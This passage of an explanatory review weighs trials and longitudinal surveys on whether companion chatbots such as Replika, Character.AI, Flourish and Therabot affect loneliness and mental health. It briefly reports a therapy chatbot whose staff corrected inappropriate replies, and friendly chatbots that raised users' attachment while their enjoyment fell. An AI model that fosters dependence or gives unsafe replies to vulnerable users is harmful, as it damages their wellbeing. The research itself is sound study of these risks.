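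In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ, a chatbot with or without memory, and either emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or debates about UK policy. About 90% of those who started completed the four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered the health questions again about a month later.

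### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (enjoying it) from wanting it (being motivated to seek it again). The two usually go together, but someone can keep reaching for a phone they no longer enjoy using. Kirk and colleagues measured both on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the friendly chatbots (λ above 0) with the cool ones (λ below 0).

| Measure | Lead of the friendly chatbots, in points | Change over the month |
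|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Lead shrank from about 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) | Lead did not change significantly |
| Perceived understanding | 10.3 | Fell 1.7 a week across all groups |
| Sadness at the end of the week's chats | 6.0 | Rose 1.9 a week across all groups |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

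The friendly chatbots' lead in engagement fell by 62%. Their ratings dropped by 0.17 points a session, while those of the cool chatbots rose by 0.19. There were 19 steps between the first session and the twentieth:

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points, or about 62% of 11

Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people finding the cool chatbots more appealing over time, and the rest from people finding the friendly ones less appealing. A company that tested both versions for one day would overestimate how much its users would prefer the friendly one a month later.

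Perceived understanding combined feeling connected to the AI, feeling understood by it, and feeling that it was aware of one's thoughts, so it is close to feeling heard. It was higher with the friendly chatbots but also fell faster with them. Across all groups, it fell by an average of about 5 points between the first and fourth weekly ratings. The decline could be due to users noticing repeated tactics, but the researchers did not test this explanation, and fading novelty could have had the same effect.

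Participants nevertheless became sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress, and it was the trial's main measure of wanting. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily growing attachment.

At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once, with no extra pay for staying. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had only one session, though participants were not randomly assigned to the longer or shorter study. The friendly chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cool ones, and some people probably said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

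Averages could hide the people most at risk, so the researchers also looked at how each person's ratings changed. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a friendly chatbot instead of a cool one. The figure was one in 11 when they compared a friendly chatbot that had emotional conversations with a cool one that debated policy. These estimates are based only on the direction of change, so a trivial fall in liking counts the same as a large one. The pattern is a possible warning sign, but it cannot show that anyone had become dependent.

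Participants' behaviour after the other trials looks less like craving. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the Replika trial, 22% of the chatbot users who responded said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing. But these participants had been paid to use a companion they had not chosen, and someone who installs Replika after a divorce may find it harder to stop using.

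Both liking and wanting peaked at moderate friendliness, around λ = 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become more relationship-seeking each year, with the typical 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore already close to the level that participants liked most and grew most attached to.

### Better moods without better health

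The friendly chatbots in this trial also improved people's mood more than the cool ones did, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation. The benefit shrank by 0.12 points a session, or about 2.3 points over the month. The cool chatbots showed no significant decline.

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined these into a score for emotional health and another for social health. Compared with the cool chatbots, the friendly ones made a difference of 0.00 SD to emotional health and 0.04 SD to social health. Neither difference was significant.

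The topic of conversation made a small difference, but only after a month. By then, people who had discussed their feelings and personal problems had worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 SD.

To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had a single session. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations (a difference of 0.01 SD), but 0.09 SD better after a month of political ones. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. This is plausible but uncertain, because people who sign up for four weeks of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for one. The margin of error printed for the political group (0.08 to 0.25) also fits badly with an estimate of 0.09, so one of these numbers is probably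 wrong.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar hint in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

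Loneliness and time spent socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. Everyone used a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to chatbot use. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

In the trial, software classified 47% of the chatbot's text messages as empathic, but only 29% of those in the neutral voice. If empathic wording relieved loneliness over a month, the people who typed should have ended up less lonely than those who heard the neutral voice. Instead, after adjustment for time spent chatting, they were slightly lonelier than those who used either voice. The adjustment weakens this result because people with a voice chatbot also chatted for longer, so comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the random assignment.

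People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for participants' initial loneliness. But participants chose how much to chat beyond the minimum. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result.

Participants who thought the chatbot recognised their negative feelings and showed concern also socialised more with other people, while those who thought it shared their emotions were more dependent on it. Both links were weak, and Fang and colleagues treat them as ideas for further research. Still, the links suggest that believing a chatbot understands emotions may have different consequences from believing that it feels them.

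### Apps built around exercises

The trials that found benefits tested apps that give users something to do besides talk. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, studied Flourish, a wellness app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks it over with them and then suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things, complimenting someone or taking a mindful walk. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to have the app for six weeks or to carry on without it.

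Loneliness fell in both groups over the term as students settled in, but a little faster among those with the app. Students with the app also gained in belonging, resilience and, most clearly, positive mood, where the gap between the groups was 0.33 SD by week six. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative mood. It therefore seems to have added some good feelings without reducing bad ones, whereas Sam eased negative mood but, as Li told Hepburn, did nothing for positive mood.

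The statistical evidence is weak. Six of the eight main outcomes were significant, but their p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, and with eight tests some results may look significant by chance. None of the six would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests (Benjamini–Hochberg), though one version of the results misses narrowly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. De Freitas, a co-author, advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data at the three sites declare no conflicts.

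Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness, produced much larger changes. They developed it from therapist–patient dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to examine unhelpful thoughts and change how they respond to them. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

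Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list.

These percentages overstate what Therabot contributed, because they compare its users' symptoms with those at the start of the trial. If depression scores fell from 20 to 10 with the app and from 20 to 15 on the waiting list, the users' symptoms would have halved, but only 5 of the 10 points could be due to the app.

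Users also rated their working bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. But professionals supervised the chatbot during the trial. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. In Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the researchers repeat their warning that such systems can endanger users in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

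### Why only some trials found gains

The hours of use in this table are rough estimates from the instructions or from reported use.

| Chatbot | What it offered | What the comparison group did | Participants | Time with the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | Company | Wrote one sentence a day | New students | 8–10 messages a day | No extra fall in loneliness |
| Replika | Company | Played word games | General adults | 3 hours | No significant difference |
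| Steered Llama | Friendly conversation | Talked to a cooler version | General adults | 2–3 hours | No gain in health |
| ChatGPT | Free or set topics | Used other versions of ChatGPT | General adults | 2½ hours | No test against going without |
| Flourish | Conversation and exercises | Carried on as usual | Students | ½–2 hours | Small gains, none in stress |
| Therabot | Therapy | Joined a waiting list | Adults with or at risk of a disorder | 6 hours | Large falls in symptoms |

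The amount of use explains little, since Flourish took up the least time and still did better than three hours of Replika.

The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the split in results. People who get a new app may improve because they expect to, because someone is paying attention to them, or because they stop each day to think about how they feel. A waiting list provides none of these influences, so they all add to the chatbot's apparent effect, while a daily diary provides some of them. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long trial of daily chats, people who only answered questions also became less lonely. Flourish's small advantage might have disappeared if the comparison group had kept a diary, and Cachia and colleagues accept that general engagement could explain some of their results. Heinz and colleagues also call for a trial of Therabot against an active comparison.

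The exercises the chatbots offered could matter just as much, because they can change what someone does after the conversation ends. A student who compliments a classmate because Sunnie suggested it may make a friend, which a sympathetic reply about having no friends would not achieve. Cachia and colleagues suspect that this push towards other people helped to reduce loneliness. Therabot's makers draw a similar distinction, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

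The trials cannot separate these two explanations, because both apps with exercises were compared with a group that got nothing, while neither companion app was. The comparison of steered chatbots comes closest to testing content, because they all used the same underlying model and differed only in friendliness, topic and memory. Talking about feelings had slightly worse results than talking about policy. But these were open conversations with a general-purpose model, and Kirk and colleagues say their findings do not cover AI trained for therapy.

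Therabot's users also had more room to improve than ordinary students. This may explain why Therabot's effects were much larger than Flourish's, and why Flourish had no measurable effect on depression or stress. It does not explain why Flourish reduced loneliness slightly when Sam did not, since both trials recruited ordinary students. Petrova reports that most students in the Sam trial were not very lonely at the start, but those with a human partner improved.

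The outcomes also differ. Therabot's main results concern depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and a person can recover from depression and still be lonely. A better test would recruit lonely people and randomly assign them to a companion chatbot, a chatbot with exercises, the same exercises on paper, or a waiting list. If the chatbot with exercises helped more than the paper version, the conversation itself must have added something.

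### What a null result can exclude

A null result means that a trial did not detect a difference. How much it rules out depends mostly on how many people took part. Researchers express this with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. For two groups of n people each, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by about:

1.96 × √(2/n) SD

The Replika trial had about 78 people in each group, which gives a margin of error of 0.31 SD either way. Even if its estimate for loneliness had been exactly zero, Replika could still have raised or lowered loneliness by about 3 points on a questionnaire with an SD of 10. The relief after each daily chat in the week-long experiment was only 0.20 SD, so the Replika trial could easily have missed a lasting benefit of that size.

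Sam's trial had about 99 students in each group, so the same formula gives a margin of 0.28 SD. Adjusting for how lonely each student was at the start would shrink the margin to about 0.17 SD if scores before and after the trial had a correlation of 0.8. A small benefit from Sam is therefore still possible.

The trial of steered chatbots rules out a much wider range of effects. The interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so on average the friendly chatbots were at most very slightly better or worse for it than the cool ones. The interval for social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10 SD, so a small gain is possible.

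The narrow interval applies only to the difference between the friendly and cool versions of the chatbot. Everyone in the month-long trial talked to a chatbot, so this difference would have been zero if both versions had helped equally. The trial shows that extra friendliness added almost nothing to health over four weeks. It provides much weaker evidence about whether a month with a chatbot is better than a month without one, because the only relevant comparison, with single sessions, was not randomised.

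Some people may also benefit even when the average effect is near zero. If one person in ten improved by half an SD and nobody else changed, the average gain would be 0.05 SD, at the edge of the interval for emotional health. Those who improved might include the people for whom companion apps seem most useful, such as housebound people who speak to nobody for days. Dunn, the senior researcher on Sam's trial, thinks chatbots might help isolated older people, since students have many other chances to meet someone. The chatbot could also have harmed a few people without moving the average far from zero.

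Participants in the companion trials, like those in the week of daily chats, talked on schedule whether or not they were lonely that day. Someone who opens an app only after a bad phone call with their mother might benefit more. A trial could test this by giving half of a group of lonely people a companion to use whenever they liked. It would need about 1,570 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 0.1 SD, or about 570 if it adjusted for starting scores, assuming the same correlation of 0.8.

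## Studies that follow users for months or a year

The trials ended after eight weeks at most. To study longer periods, researchers survey people who have chosen to use chatbots, then survey them again months later. These people use chatbots as they like, which is more realistic than a daily task for pay. But heavy users may differ from other people in many ways, so it is harder to tell what the chatbot caused.

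### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot

If a single survey shows that people who talk to chatbots for company are lonelier than others, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to chatbots. With two surveys, researchers can fit a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

later loneliness = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier use + error

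later use = p + q × earlier use + r × earlier loneliness + error

The constants a and p set the overall level, and the error is the part the equation doesn't predict. The coefficients b and q measure stability, so b is high if the people who were lonely in January are mostly still lonely in May. Among people who were equally lonely at first, c is positive if the heavier chatbot users ended up lonelier. Among people who used chatbots equally at first, r is positive if the lonelier ones went on to use them more. If all the variables are in standard deviations (SDs) and c is 0.05, someone who used chatbots 1 SD more than an equally lonely person should be 0.05 SD lonelier at the next survey.

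An unmeasured cause can still distort the results. Suppose a long illness keeps some people at home, which makes them lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot, but the chatting itself has no effect on their loneliness. People answer differently in good and bad weeks, so two people with the same loneliness score may not usually be equally lonely. The heavier chatbot user is more likely to be the housebound one, who was having a good week. By the next survey, that person is back to their usual loneliness, and the chatbot seems to have caused the increase.

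Suppose that loneliness scores at the two surveys have a correlation of 0.7, and that chatbot use at the first survey has a correlation of 0.2 with loneliness at both. The model would then give:

c = (0.2 − 0.2 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.06

The chatbot would appear to make people lonelier by 0.06 SD even though it had no effect at all.

When a study surveys people three or more times, researchers can use a random-intercept model to estimate each person's usual chatbot use and loneliness. They can then test whether people who use a chatbot more than usual are lonelier than usual later. This accounts for stable differences between people, such as a long illness, but not for changes in their lives. If a close friend moves away in March, the loss may lead someone to chat more in April and also leave them lonely in August.

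### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found links in both directions between loneliness and turning to AI for companionship. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 adult participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, and could take part in four surveys, four months apart. Only 979 completed all four, and another 466 completed three.

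In each survey, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months. These purposes included companionship and regular social conversation, but also advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use each time. Because the definition is so broad, the results include many people who would not call a chatbot a companion.

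People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and more use tended to be followed by more isolation. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026), Dunn says that feelings of isolation change more easily than people's view of their social lives, so she would expect any effect to appear in those feelings first.

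That is plausible, but the difference could also be statistical. If the loneliness scores in the worked example had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the false effect would shrink from 0.06 to 0.02. A model that doesn't remove stable differences between people can therefore show an effect on a single question whose answers fluctuate and none on a steadier measure, even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

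Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, which could have driven both loneliness and chatbot use. Breakups tended to precede a fall in social connection, but neither breakups nor the other events predicted more chatbot use. These events therefore probably don't explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use, though other factors, such as worsening depression, still could. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

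### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people who already used Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. They surveyed 1,182 US adults between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

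The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to tell the chatbots personal things. The intensity score included both daily time spent and attitudes, such as pride in using chatbots. Six questions about well-being covered life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

Zhang and colleagues propose that people who start out heavily engaged tend to stay that way, that this leaves them less time for other people, and that less human contact lowers their well-being. Researchers had earlier applied this idea, called the social displacement hypothesis, to the internet and social media. Folk similarly suggests that his own results arose because people talked to an AI when talking to a person would have been more rewarding.

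The first step has good support. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (0.42 SD for each SD at the start), and they also used them more for companionship. The table shows the links between engagement, time with people and well-being at the second survey, in SDs. The models for well-being also adjusted for well-being and engagement a year earlier.

| Engagement at the second survey | Link to well-being | Link to time with people | Link of time with people to well-being | Link to well-being after accounting for time with people |
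|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.05 (not significant) |

These associations are small. A 1 SD difference in intensity went with a difference of about a tenth of a point on the seven-point well-being scale.

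Zhang and colleagues write that reduced contact with people mainly explains the links between engagement and lower well-being. Their own figures suggest that it explains less than a third. For intensity, the path through time with people is:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Most of the original link, −0.06 of −0.08, remains unexplained, though it is no longer statistically significant. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the unexplained link was −0.11 and significant.

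The timing is a more serious problem. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they cannot show that anyone's human contact had fallen. They measured chatbot use and well-being in that survey too, so the same results could appear if people had become depressed first, then stopped seeing their friends and started talking to a chatbot instead. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not significantly predict their later well-being once the model included their later use.

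The researchers tried to address this by estimating people's use between the surveys. Use was still linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start and less to use at the end. One would expect this if much of the link came from people's circumstances at the time of the second survey.

### What losing 63% of the sample may do

About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them, so most of the 743 people missing from the second survey had not refused to take part. But those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, had lower well-being and were more often single than those who did not return.

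The fall in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, is a misleading measure of change over the year. The first average includes everyone, but the second includes only those who returned, who had lower well-being to begin with.

Dropout can also create a link between use and well-being. Suppose that after a year, 50 of 100 heavy users are better off and 50 are worse off, and the same is true of 100 light users. If 16 of the heavy users who are better off and 24 of those who are worse off answer the follow-up survey, 60% of the remaining heavy users will be worse off. If equal numbers of light users from each half answer, heavy use will look harmful. The bias could equally go the other way if the people whom chatbots harmed most were the least likely to answer.

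Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results for it. The estimate relied partly on how many Prolific tasks people had previously completed, since experienced participants were much more likely to come back. The correction works only if its assumptions about why people left are right, and the researchers accept that it cannot show what happened to the people who left.

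### Opening up to a chatbot

For an earlier paper, *The Rise of AI Companions*, much of the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once, and 237 of them also shared their chats. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The samples probably overlap, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

Only 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, although 51% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being. Among them, greater willingness to disclose personal things also went with lower well-being, while among other users it went with slightly higher well-being. The coefficient for disclosure was 0.08 for the other users, and for the companionship users it was:

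0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

This is a large difference, but it comes from only about 133 people. The difference was not significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship.

The shared chats extend over time, but the researchers measured well-being only once, so all of the study's associations with well-being are cross-sectional. The survey therefore cannot show that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, which is how Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the result.

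What people disclosed suggests a simpler explanation, that those who disclosed the most may already have been distressed. In the conversations where people disclosed the most, 60.8% of the content that the researchers classified concerned emotional distress and 18.0% concerned suicidal thoughts. Someone who writes about wanting to die would probably score low on well-being whatever the chatbot replied. The follow-up a year later adds little, because the link it found between disclosure and well-being was weak and not quite significant.

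The earlier survey also found that more intensive use in general went with higher well-being, while the follow-up found the opposite. The two analyses adjust for different things, and only the follow-up accounts for how people felt a year before. Happier people may be prouder of their hobbies, which would raise their intensity scores.

### Feeling supported and becoming more anxious

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Jiangnan Hu, 2026) measured how supported students felt rather than how much they used chatbots. Hu surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times during one semester, about eight weeks apart. The students used general tools such as ChatGPT, Doubao and DeepSeek. They rated 20 statements about practical help, information and comfort, including "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for."

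| Link to the next survey, in SDs | First to second survey | Second to third survey |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chatbot support to loneliness | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| Perceived chatbot support to social anxiety | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Social anxiety to loneliness | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Students who felt more supported at the second survey were less lonely at the third than equally lonely classmates who felt less supported. The difference was about 0.9 points on a scale from 8 to 32 for each SD of perceived support. But students who felt more supported also became more anxious about dealing with people, and more anxious students later became lonelier. The path from support at the first survey through anxiety at the second to loneliness at the third is:

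0.16 × 0.23 ≈ 0.04

This is much smaller than the direct link of −0.17, so on balance perceived support predicted less loneliness in the second half of the semester.

One explanation for the anxiety is that an undemanding chatbot gives students less practice with people. However, Hu did not measure time spent with other people, and notes that anxious students may rely more on chatbots. Hu tried to use a random-intercept model to separate stable differences between students from changes within each student, but the model did not converge on stable estimates. With the remaining model, Hu could not tell whether a student became more anxious after feeling supported by a chatbot or had always been more anxious than the questionnaire suggested.

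Hu recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in, so the analysis treats classmates' answers as independent and probably overstates the certainty of the results. Some of the depression figures are also hard to reconcile, because the average score barely changed between the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45) while the share of students above the cutoff of 10 rose from 55% to 73%.

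### How far the trials contradict these studies

Trials of companion chatbots found no clear effect on loneliness after two to four weeks, but this doesn't rule out the small associations in the longer studies. The Replika trial was far too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.08 SD. Chatbot use might also take longer than a month to displace friendships. A person might lose a friend after turning down invitations for a year, but is unlikely to lose one by chatting for ten minutes a day for three weeks.

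Besides lacking random assignment, the longer studies can miss effects that occurred before the first survey. About half of the Character.AI users had already been on the platform for more than a year by then. If the chatbots had made them happier or unhappier during that time, their starting scores would already include the change, and a model that adjusts for those scores would not count it. In a trial, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring people before their first conversation with a chatbot.

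In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 22 empirical studies of reliance on and attachment to conversational AI. Yan judged that none supported a firm causal model, six offered moderate evidence about the direction of effects, and 16 offered weaker evidence.

### Who seems to gain or lose

In Hu's study, the benefit appeared mainly among students who already had good support from family and friends. For them, 1 SD more perceived chatbot support predicted loneliness 0.29 SD lower at the next survey. For students with little human support, the difference was 0.02 SD and not significant, though the chatbot did not seem to make them lonelier.

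Hu suggests that students with people around them may use a chatbot to sort out their feelings before asking someone for help. Consistent with this, in an experiment Dunn describes in the Association for Psychological Science interview, people who practised a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to go on and have it with the person concerned. Such use would add to human contact instead of displacing it.

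Other evidence suggests that lonely people benefit more. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among the loneliest. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hu, because lonely people don't always lack support. A student may have a supportive family at home and still feel lonely in a dormitory.

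Character.AI users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to come mainly for companionship. But the link between using the chatbot for companionship and lower well-being was about the same whether people had many close ties or few. Using it this way did not appear to make up for a small social network or to be especially harmful to people who had one.

Stanford HAI reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks, but the coefficients in the paper show a positive association that was stronger for people with smaller networks. Among people with an average network, well-being was 0.25 higher for each SD of intensity. This figure fell by 0.11 for each SD of network size, so it was about 0.36 for people whose networks were 1 SD smaller than average and 0.14 for those whose networks were 1 SD larger. People with small networks still had lower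 well-being overall, and these associations don't show that heavier use would help them.

A user can also feel close to a chatbot and remain lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 users in the US and UK into five groups, from those who treated AI as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds reported a much stronger sense of care and belonging, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. This was a single survey, so it cannot show whether the bond changed anyone's loneliness.

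Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if someone is starving and has nothing else, but a poor replacement for better food.
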